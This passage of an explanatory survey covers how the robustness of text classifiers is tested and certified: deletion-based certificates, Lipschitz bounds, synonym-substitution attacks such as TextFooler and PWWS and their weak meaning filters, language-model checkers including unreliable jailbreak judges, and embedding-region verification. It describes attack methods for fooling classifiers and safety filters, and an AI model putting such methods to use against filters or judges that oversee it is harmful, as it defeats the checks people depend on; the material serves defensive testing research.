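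Huang and colleagues addressed part of this problem in AdaptDel by making the deletion rate rise with length, so that roughly the same number of words remain from any long text. If that number is 20, the method deletes 80% of a 100-word text and 98% of a 1,000-word one. The proof is harder because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. Across four datasets, the mean certified radius grew by over 50% on average, mostly because of gains on long texts, with little or no loss of accuracy. AdaptDel uses a fixed minimum rate below a certain length, so it does not help with the four-word review.

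### Proof by limiting the effect of one edit

A second approach uses the classifier's scores directly, without voting or sampling. A classifier usually gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the top score and another class's score. If one edit can change the margin by at most *G*, then *k* edits can change it by at most *kG*, so the answer cannot change while the margin is larger than *kG*. *G* is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. With a margin of 2.3 and *G* = 1, the certified radius is 2 edits.

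Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived such a limit for convolutional text classifiers, which slide a small window along the characters. They bounded each layer separately and multiplied the bounds. They used ERP distance, a measure related to Levenshtein distance, because Levenshtein distance applies to characters and the later layers handle sequences of vectors. ERP distance measures an insertion or deletion by the length of the vector, and a substitution by the distance between the old and new vectors. When each vector simply stands for one character, ERP distance with the max norm equals Levenshtein distance.

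During training, the LipsLev method divides each layer's output by that layer's bound, which keeps *G* at 1 or below. On AG-News, the most accurate version classified 74.80% of articles correctly. Its verified accuracy, the share of articles both classified correctly and certified, was 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

The shortfall at one edit is partly real fragility and partly a weakness of the proof. When the researchers tried every single-character edit, 62.07% of articles stayed correct under all of them, so about 23% of all articles were robust but not certified. The exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per article, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and was too slow to run at two edits. At two edits, the strongest attack they tried left 46.47% of articles correct, so the true share of robust articles is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

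The results on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, illustrate the chain argument. In one setting, ordinary training gave 89.0% accuracy, but the limit on the effect of an edit was about 2,850 and verified accuracy was zero. Adding a strong penalty on *G* during training reduced this limit almost to zero and raised verified accuracy to 55.7%, with ordinary accuracy of 56.2%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would also score 55.7%, so the penalty had made the model robust mainly by making it nearly constant. Dividing by the layer bounds gave 62.8% accuracy and 7.3% verified accuracy in the same setting.

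LipsLev's certificates hold with certainty, whereas those from random deletion hold with a stated probability. But AdaptDel reports that LipsLev has much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than its own method. LipsLev also does not cover transformers, the design behind current language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three main reasons: standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, nobody had a way to bound the effect of the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens, and removing the tokenizer does not help because transformers classify text poorly when they read it one character at a time.

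Recent surveys list no replacement for LipsLev. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as its example for certifying language models, and the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still describes it as a first step.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduces ProxC, a more direct successor to random deletion that aims to avoid the thousands of runs each certificate needs. ProxC computes these certificates only for a few hundred sample inputs and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then certifies a new input if the classifier's confidence on one randomly altered copy is above the threshold. Certifying takes a single run, although choosing the answer still takes a vote of 50 runs.

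The guarantee is that, averaged over many inputs, the method should wrongly approve at most 5%. A wrong approval means certifying an input after an attacker has changed the system's answer to it. The guarantee does not apply to any particular text, and the errors may be concentrated in one class.

On AG-News, with CERT-ED supplying the expensive certificates, the results were:

| Number of edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
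|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified, CERT-ED | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 14.5% |
| Correct and certified, ProxC | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

ProxC's figures cover only insertions, while CERT-ED's cover all three kinds of edit, so the comparison is biased in ProxC's favour. ProxC could suit a service that screens large volumes of text and sends doubtful cases to the full certificate, but it would not suit a task where one particular answer has to be right.

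### What lies outside the radius

A certificate covers edits counted in one unit, such as words or characters, and converting it to another unit can weaken the guarantee. Changing a letter inside a word counts as one word edit, but inserting a space in "together" to make "to gether" counts as two, a substitution and an insertion. A certificate for 6 word edits therefore guarantees robustness to only 3 arbitrary character edits. A certificate for 2 character edits covers changing "now" to "not", but not inserting the word "not", which takes 4 character edits including the space.

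Certificates mostly don't cover rewordings of longer texts. The median certificate for a film review covers changes to 2 words out of about 231, and rewriting even one sentence usually changes more than that. Huang and colleagues accept this limitation in AdaptDel, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Some researchers respond by allowing only synonyms, which lets them certify more substitutions at once but relies on a list of words that really are interchangeable.

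Attackers can also make more edits than the certificate covers. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues ran DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words, on 1,000 film reviews. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 49.9% with voting, and from 94.8% to 30.0% without it. Voting helped well beyond the certified radius, but it isn't guaranteed to help there against a different attack.

All of these methods certify classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot might word its reply differently for every shortened copy of a prompt, leaving no majority reply. A tester would first have to sort the replies into classes, such as "refuses" and "complies", and the certificate would cover only that classification.

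## Do word substitutions keep the meaning of a text?

Replacing "good" with "bad" counts as one word edit, the same as replacing it with "fine". Testers can keep the edit count but allow only replacements that mean the same as the original word. They choose which positions may change and list the permitted replacements for each. The neighbourhood then contains every text formed by keeping the original word or using a listed replacement at each of these positions.

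For "The film was good", a tester might allow "movie" or "picture" in place of "film", and "fine" or "decent" in place of "good". With three choices at each of two positions, the neighbourhood has nine texts, including the original. "The film was not good" and "An enjoyable thriller" are both outside it, the first because the tester has not allowed insertions. Longer texts have far more neighbours. With eight synonyms for each of ten words, the neighbourhood has 9¹⁰ texts, or about 3.5 billion.

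If every listed word is interchangeable with the original, all of these texts have the same correct label and nobody needs to read them. But if just one of the eight replacements at each of the ten positions is wrong, only (8/9)¹⁰ of the texts, about 31%, contain no wrong words.

### Where the replacements come from

One source of substitute words is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". In the sense used here, the only synonym of "recommend" is "commend". In another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that pools the two sets can produce "I highly urge it".

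PWWS, an attack program that searches for replacements that fool a classifier, pools the sets in this way. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that it had replaced in 4,140 news articles. About 20% of the replacements matched the original word's sense, while about 75% were synonyms of a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. A program identified the senses, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large.

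Another source of replacements is word embeddings. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "good" ends up close to "bad". Researchers therefore adjust the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, then use a word's nearest neighbours as its replacements. A third source is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The model suggests words that fit the sentence, but "bad" fits "The film was ___" as well as "good" does.

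Chiang and Lee looked at words that an attack had replaced in news articles. They took the top 30 candidate substitutes from each method and checked them against WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
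| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column probably overstates the problem, because nobody rated those words by hand and some may be acceptable in context even though WordNet does not list them. But bad candidates reach the final texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, shows two altered versions of a sentence from a machine learning paper. In one, "the model" has become "the paragon", and in the other, "implicit relation discovery" has become "explicit relation discovery".

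### Filters in place of a distance

Attack programs use filters meant to remove bad candidates. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) distinguish between restrictions on which words a program may try and limits on how far the finished text may be from the original. A typical limit is a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. Many programs also run a grammar checker and cap the number of words changed.

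These filters are still in use. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate text on its similarity to the original, the share of words changed, new grammatical errors and how predictable the wording is. It measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a 2018 model that turns sentences into embeddings, and checks grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source checker.

Chiang and Lee tested how well such filters work, and all of them let a lot through:

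- **Sentence similarity.** They replaced up to ten words in news articles with common words picked at random, and the average similarity mostly stayed above 0.80. Attacks often accept anything above about 0.85, or an even lower threshold. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms.
- **Word similarity.** With the adjusted embeddings, a threshold removes antonyms almost perfectly, but it barely separates synonyms of the right sense from synonyms of the wrong one. Other forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms, so raising the threshold favours "films" over "movie" as a replacement for "film".
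- **Grammar.** They put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, in 1,039 texts that had no detected errors. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

A cap on the number of words changed cannot make up for this, since one wrong word is enough to reverse a review.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

In the best-known check on these methods, Morris and colleagues sorted the requirements that researchers place on altered texts into four kinds: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original (for instance, with a small edit distance), and not look suspicious to a reader. Which requirements matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get past a plagiarism checker, for example, needs good grammar.

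They tested Alzantot and colleagues' program and a faster one called TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words first. Both programs are supposed to meet all four requirements. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot and colleagues' program 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one TextFooler example, a film described as a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

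Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers had rated the altered texts more favourably, but they were asked how similar the texts were to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ.

LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's changes and 32% of the other program's. According to the abstract, the overall share is 38%. People also correctly told altered film-review sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

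Morris and colleagues then changed TextFooler's filters to match human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, because people agreed at roughly that level that a swap preserves meaning. They chose a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98 in the same way, and added the grammar check. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack stopped working on most texts. All the results below are for BERT classifiers.

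| Dataset | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR, film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, same task on more varied text | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Stricter filters remove good replacements along with bad ones, so the drop of 71 to 88 percentage points does not mean that BERT is robust to real synonyms. Most of the drop came from the word-similarity threshold. Without it, the attack again succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, while removing the grammar check made little difference. Chiang and Lee found that the replacements that pass the stricter filters are often other forms of the same word, many of them ungrammatical. The right-hand column therefore measures robustness to a small and odd set of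 changes.

The study also showed that comparing attacks that use different neighbourhoods is misleading. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of Alzantot and colleagues' program because TextFooler accepted worse texts. When Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same filters, the older search method did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

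### When the filter makes the mistake

If a tester uses one model to check the inputs for another, a failed test may be due to an error in the checking model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls an altered text a second-order example if its meaning has changed but the similarity filter accepts it. A first-order example keeps the original meaning, but the classifier mislabels it.

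His example comes from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack changes the first sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switches its answer to "contradiction". But the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so a test with a threshold of 0.9 would record the classifier's correct answer as a failure.

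Morris attacked the filters directly to test how easily they could be fooled. His program replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity above the threshold. Ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as his attacks on the filters, so he suggests that most of the classifier failures found by such attacks may be genuine.

This evidence is fairly weak because the antonym attack had to change at least three words, whereas a synonym attack could stop after one. Morris also took his synonyms from WordNet and assumed that those passing the filter kept the meaning, which is doubtful given Chiang and Lee's figures. Edit distance avoids second-order examples because computing it involves no model.

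### How many words a classifier can withstand

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies Kwiatkowska and Zhang's idea of a maximal safe radius, *R*, to text by counting replaced words. An attack that succeeds by replacing *k* words shows that *R* is at most *k* − 1. A program that tries every combination of up to *r* permitted replacements and finds no error shows that *R* is at least *r*.

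In the example with ten positions and eight synonyms each, there are 2,961 texts with at most two replacements and 64,401 with at most three, counting the original. For a fixed maximum of *r* replacements, the work of checking every text grows no faster than (*nv*)ʳ, where *n* is the number of words and *v* is the largest number of choices at any position. This check is manageable for small *r* and gives a certificate that holds with certainty for those replacement lists.

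Yang and colleagues allowed up to five replacements per word, taken from a thesaurus and filtered by embedding similarity. The table shows the share of texts for which they could prove that BERT withstands every combination of these replacements.

| Dataset | Average words | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB | 215 | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
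| SNLI | 8 | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Certifying an IMDB review at three words took nearly two hours on average. Their attack, which gives an upper bound on *R*, fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that it had classified correctly, replacing an average of 4.5 words. So for most reviews, *R* is only a few words.

Random replacements are much less dangerous. Yang and colleagues estimated the share of texts in a neighbourhood that the classifier gets right, allowing up to a quarter of the words to change. To be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, a tester needs more than

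ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random samples. With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, that is about 4,800, and they used 5,000. For 90.7% of IMDB reviews, BERT was right on more than 90% of the samples. So wrong answers exist close to nearly every review, but a user who happens to choose different synonyms is unlikely to hit one.

Both measures depend on the replacement lists. Raina and Gales define a text's fragility as the smallest embedding distance at which an attack succeeds. They found little agreement between attack methods on which texts are most fragile. Other researchers certify robustness over whole regions of embedding space instead of lists of words. These regions include points that match no real word.

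### Same label, different meaning

Despite these problems, substitution tests are useful. They take little effort to run: TextFooler needed no human labelling and ran the classifier an average of 77 times per text on film-review sentences. They are also repeatable, because two classifiers can be tested with the same lists and thresholds. And they find real faults. With the strict filters, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive, though no reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed.

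In a sentiment test, a substitution also only has to preserve the label, not the whole meaning. In one of its less natural outputs, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which still sounds more like praise than criticism.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people about both label and meaning. They showed 378 participants texts from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of altered texts, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. The source of the replacements seems to matter a lot:

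| Attack | Source of replacements | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | masked model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | masked model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA (a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack) | adjusted embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | adjusted embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 |

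The other three attacks ranged from 63.5% to 87.5%. Results for TextFooler and FGA did not differ statistically significantly from those for unaltered texts, even though participants thought the meaning had only partly survived. Adjusted embeddings supply few exact synonyms, but they exclude antonyms, which may matter more for sentiment.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether readers gave the original label, so limiting the number of changes did little to preserve the label. More changes did make texts look more suspicious. Participants thought 60.3% of the altered texts were computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. This is a problem for an attacker who needs to fool human readers, but not for a tester who only wants to copy the original labels to the altered texts. The study covered only sentiment, in texts of up to 50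 words.

Other attacks can preserve meaning much less often. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that both removes words and replaces them with suggestions from a masked language model. Human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they read kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. These texts all came from one dataset, and 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, so this is probably a harder case than most.

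### Language models as checkers

Asking people about every altered text would remove the main advantage of these tests, so researchers have started to use large language models to check the texts instead. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that up to 87.9% of the examples from existing attacks were invalid, even with a similarity filter. The researchers used GPT-4 to help build a dataset of about 13,000 validity judgements, then trained a smaller model on it to score new examples.

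Such a checker can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of whether texts had the same meaning with those of two people, using 150 examples from several attacks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.68 and 0.64 with the two people, who scored 0.63 with each other. This suggests that a better checker would be hard to recognise, because the human judgements are uncertain too.

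Good agreement on one set of texts, however, may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied a different task, in which language models judge whether an attack has made another model produce harmful output. These judges usually agree closely with people on fixed test sets, but on 6,442 human-checked samples from typical attack settings, they did only slightly better than chance on average.

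The risk is greatest when the checker's score also guides the search. The program then looks for texts that change the classifier's output and score well on the checker, and a text whose meaning has changed can meet both conditions if the checker fails to detect the change. Testers who use a checker this way should have people read a sample of the texts found, and report both the attack's success rate and the share of sampled texts whose correct label stayed the same.

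## Can distance between embeddings stand in for distance in meaning?

Edit counts and word lists give testers a set of separate texts, with no continuous path between them. Embeddings represent text as lists of numbers, so testers can reuse methods that researchers developed for images. They can draw a ball around the embedding of "The film was good", containing every vector within distance ε, and check whether a classifier gives the same answer throughout. If texts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings, the ball should include the embeddings of rewordings without testers having to list them.

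An attack program can search such a ball efficiently. The gradient of the classifier's score shows which way to move each number in the embedding to lower the score fastest. The program can therefore adjust hundreds of numbers in one step instead of trying replacement words one at a time.

Programs called verifiers can also prove things about a whole region of embeddings. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two numbers in a tiny embedding, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the score is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the answer is "positive" for all of the infinitely many vectors in that region. In a real network, many verifiers repeat this calculation layer by layer, and the limits get looser with each layer. As a result, they may fail to prove that the answer stays the same even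 when it does.

### The ball and the texts inside it

Almost every vector in a ball matches no text, which is why La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, distinguish the ball from the "discrete ball", the set of real texts inside it. If *x* is the list of word embeddings for a text, then:

- the ball contains every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε;
- the discrete ball contains only those *x*′ in which each word's vector belongs to a real word.

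A proof for the ball also covers the discrete ball, but a classifier can be right on every text in the discrete ball and wrong elsewhere in the ball. Suppose "fine" is at distance 0.4 from "good" and "decent" is at 0.5, and the classifier treats all three as positive but misclassifies a vector at distance 0.2 that matches no word. A verifier can then certify only balls around "good" with a radius below 0.2, which contain no other word.

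A ball can also contain real words that it should leave out, because embeddings often put "bad" close to "good". If "bad" is at distance 0.3 from "good" and "fine" is at 0.4, every ball centred on "good" that includes "fine" also includes "bad".

The norm determines how much several words can change at once. With the straight-line norm, a radius of 0.5 allows one word to move by 0.5, or four words to move by 0.25 each, because √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. With the max norm, every number in every word's embedding can change by ε at the same time. Under either norm, the ball contains only texts with the same number of words as the original, as with word substitutions.

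Sentence embeddings remove this restriction by representing a sentence of any length as one vector of fixed length. But a tester can no longer look up which texts are in the ball, because a program would have to check the distance to every possible sentence instead of every word in the vocabulary.

### Cubes and boxes

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the meanings of the sentences that fall in it. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) measured this gap for two classifiers that could filter a chatbot's input. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. Its dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 3,400 such questions (including 680 ambiguous ones) and 3,400 other sentences. The other classifier detects requests for medical advice, using 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical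 queries.

Each classifier is a small network with two layers, of 128 and 2 units, and its input is an embedding of 30 numbers. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, produces the embeddings. The classifiers correctly classified 93.57% of robot test sentences and 94.49% of medical ones.

Casadio and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a region around a sentence's embedding. The first, an ε-cube, contains every vector whose coordinates are all within ε of the original's, so it is a ball under the max norm. For the second, they changed the sentence in several ways, embedded the variants, and took the smallest box containing those embeddings and the original's. If two variants and the original have embeddings (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9), the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. They also rotated the data first to make the boxes fit more tightly.

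The robot boxes came from six kinds of word change: deleting a word, repeating one, swapping the order, negating a verb, and changing a verb's tense or number. Negation is safe here because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity. The medical boxes came from rewordings by Polyjuice, a program based on the language model GPT-2.

They used three measures:

- **Verifiability** is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right class throughout.
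- **Generalisability** is the share of newly generated variants whose embeddings fall inside at least one region.
- **Embedding error** is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

The table gives the first two for networks with ordinary training. Of the two verifiers, ERAN uses approximate limits like those in the example above, while Marabou is slower but more exact. The last row for each dataset describes a single box around all the sentences of the class, shrunk to exclude known examples of the other class.

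| Dataset and region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot, one large box | 0.00% | not reported | 50.91% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
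| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes from rewordings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical, one large box | 0.00% | not reported | 37.13% |

The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing. The 989 medical cubes contained only ten of the 11,209 new variants. The guarantee would apply to hardly any sentence that a user might type, so a tester who reported only the 97.86% would make it seem stronger than it is.

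Making the cubes ten times wider multiplies their volume by 10³⁰ in 30 dimensions. The wider cubes contain many more variants, but ERAN can verify few or none of these cubes. The robot boxes contain a larger share of the variants than the wide cubes, and ERAN verifies more of them, although their average volume is only slightly larger. So the shape of a region matters as well as its size. ERAN also verifies more of the medical boxes than of the wide cubes, but the medical boxes contain almost the same share of variants despite having about 200 times the volume.

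The generalisability figures in this table count variants in every region, verified or not. The 47.67% for robot variants is therefore not the share with a guarantee, since Marabou verified only 11.69% of the boxes. The new variants included the same six kinds of word change used to draw the robot boxes, which favours boxes over cubes.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants inside verified boxes. They drew the boxes around a mixture of character changes, word changes and rewordings by Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. With ordinary training, verified boxes contained 2.85% of new robot variants and 58.82% of medical ones. These figures are a better guide to the protection a user would get, and they suggest that the method's success depends heavily on the task.

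Verification results also depend on the verifier. Given the same network and the same set of medical boxes, four verifiers verified between 29.10% and 88.41% of the boxes.

### Wrong sentences in verified regions

If a verified region contains a sentence of the wrong class, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong. For example, Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question about identity. If both sentences fall in one verified region, the classifier must treat both as identity questions.

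Casadio and colleagues found few such errors. They generated variants of sentences from the other class and checked whether any landed in the boxes. Five of the 14 combinations of dataset, embedding model and training method had at least one affected box, all with the robot dataset. The worst had 3 affected boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%. Some of these cases came from doubtful labels. For example, the dataset labels the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as not about identity.

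The 0.09% probably understates the problem. With one embedding model, the same set of boxes had no affected boxes for one network and two for another, so the count seems to include only verified boxes, but the percentage is out of all 3,400. About 744 boxes were verified in the worst case, so 3 affected boxes would be about 0.4% of them.

The measure also misses some errors. When Vicuna rewords an identity question so badly that it is no longer one, the result still counts as a variant of the right class, so finding it in a box raises generalisability instead of embedding error. Two annotators read 50 of Vicuna's rewordings for each dataset. They judged the label still correct for 78% and 70% of the robot sentences, and for 88% and 74% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues also did not search for sentences designed to land in the wrong region, which an attacker might do.

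### What cosine similarity measures

Testers often use cosine similarity instead of drawing a region. For embeddings *x* and *y*, it is

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

where *x* · *y* is the dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. The formula ignores the lengths of the two vectors and measures only the angle between them. Whether that angle reflects meaning depends on how the embedding model was trained.

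Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the cosine similarity between embeddings is arbitrary for some models. They studied recommender systems, which give each user and item an embedding and use the dot product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item. Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The films' dot products with the user are 5 and 1, so the system recommends the first film. The cosine similarity between the films is 0.

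If we multiply the first number in each film's embedding by 10 and divide the first number in the user's by 10, the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the user becomes (0.3, 2). The dot products are still 5 and 1, so the predictions don't change, but the similarity between the films rises to 0.98. If we instead multiply the films' second numbers by 10 and divide the user's second number by 10, the similarity is −0.98. The predictions are the same in each case, so we can't use them to tell which similarity is right.

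Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective allows embeddings to be rescaled in ways that change their similarities, while another fixes the similarities. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, different rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity. Their proof covers only linear models, and they expect deep networks to have the same problem, or a worse one, but did not test any.

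Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is a mismatch between the training objective and the measure. Training that forces every embedding to have length 1 generally rules out rescaling, because rescaling would change some of the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary choice of scaling has already affected their directions.

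For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity also has a simple relation to ordinary distance:

1 − cos(*x*, *y*) = ½‖*x* − *y*‖².

For embeddings scaled to unit length, a cosine threshold defines a ball. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.85 is the same as requiring a straight-line distance of at most √0.3, or about 0.55. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. If *y* is at 60 degrees from both *x* and *z*, on opposite sides, its cosine distance to each is 0.5, but the cosine distance from *x* to *z* is 1.5. A tester who needs the triangle inequality can use the angle or the straight-line distance, which rank neighbours in the same order as cosine distance.

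Bouhsine also claims that similarity scores from sentence-embedding models trained this way reflect real relationships in meaning, but does not test this. The angle between two embeddings could be well defined and still not reflect how similar the sentences are in meaning.

Similarity scores depend on how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared embeddings of the same word used twice in the same sense. In its regression, similarity fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. If that trend holds, a word about 1,000 times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower, even though the meaning is equally well preserved. A single threshold would therefore be stricter for common words.

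Scores also vary between embedding models. Casadio and colleagues tried discarding Vicuna's rewordings if their similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. For the robot dataset, the filter kept 64% of rewordings with the smallest of three embedding models and 79% with the largest. For the medical dataset, the smallest model kept about 90%, although the two annotators gave only 74% and 70% of their sample a 3 or 4 on a four-point scale for similarity of meaning.

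Filtering still helped somewhat. With the smallest embedding model and networks trained for robustness on the boxes, it raised the share of robot boxes verified from 15.92% to 21.89%, and the share of variants inside verified boxes from 19.00% to 21.65%. But the number of affected boxes rose from one to three, so the filter had not kept out sentences of the wrong class.

### Negation and antonyms

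Negated sentences are a harder test for cosine similarity, because they share nearly all their words with the original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high similarity. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the embedding models tested did not score a sentence's paraphrase much higher than its negation, although people had rated the paraphrase almost identical in meaning to the original.

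Such errors can affect automatic marking. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the embedding model GTE-large to compare a chatbot's answer with a reference answer. The comparison also included the negation of the reference answer, which got the second-highest similarity to the reference. These examples show that the failure occurs in fairly recent models, but not how often.

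The embedding does contain some information about negation. In models that embed both text and images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of a concept from that of its negation. The difference was about 31% as long as the embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. That direction alone gave a score of 0.70 for telling images without the concept from images with it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

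By the formula above, a difference of 0.31 between two vectors of length 1 means a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Adding "not" moves the embedding in a consistent direction but not very far, so a threshold of 0.85 would accept the negated text. A classifier trained on the embeddings might still learn to use that direction, which cosine similarity treats like any other.

Chiang and Lee's tests of sentence similarity showed that antonyms cause a similar problem. Adjusted word embeddings help only a filter that compares single words, and they do not reveal a negation elsewhere in the sentence.

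Tests that isolate the effect of one word are also hard to build. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) asked a language model to write pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation word. But the example in its instructions adds "not" and also changes "captivating performances" to "underwhelming performances". If a model scored that pair as dissimilar, the cause could be "underwhelming" instead of "not".

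Embedding models can be trained to respond more strongly to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trains them on contrasting sentences generated by a language model, and reports that variety in the examples matters more than their number. But sensitivity to negation can help in one task and hurt in another. A sentiment test needs "good" and "not good" to be far apart, while the robot filter needs "are you a chatbot" and "are you not a chatbot" to be close together.

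### Training on perturbed embeddings

Embedding regions can also help to make a system more robust. Adversarial training finds inputs near each training example that the network gets wrong and trains it to answer them correctly. Finding such inputs among real texts means trying many word changes for every example. In embedding space, a program can follow the gradient:

1. Start with the embedding of a training sentence.
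2. Move each number a small step in the direction that increases the network's error.
3. If the result is outside the chosen region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat several times, then train the network to give the correct answer for the final vector.

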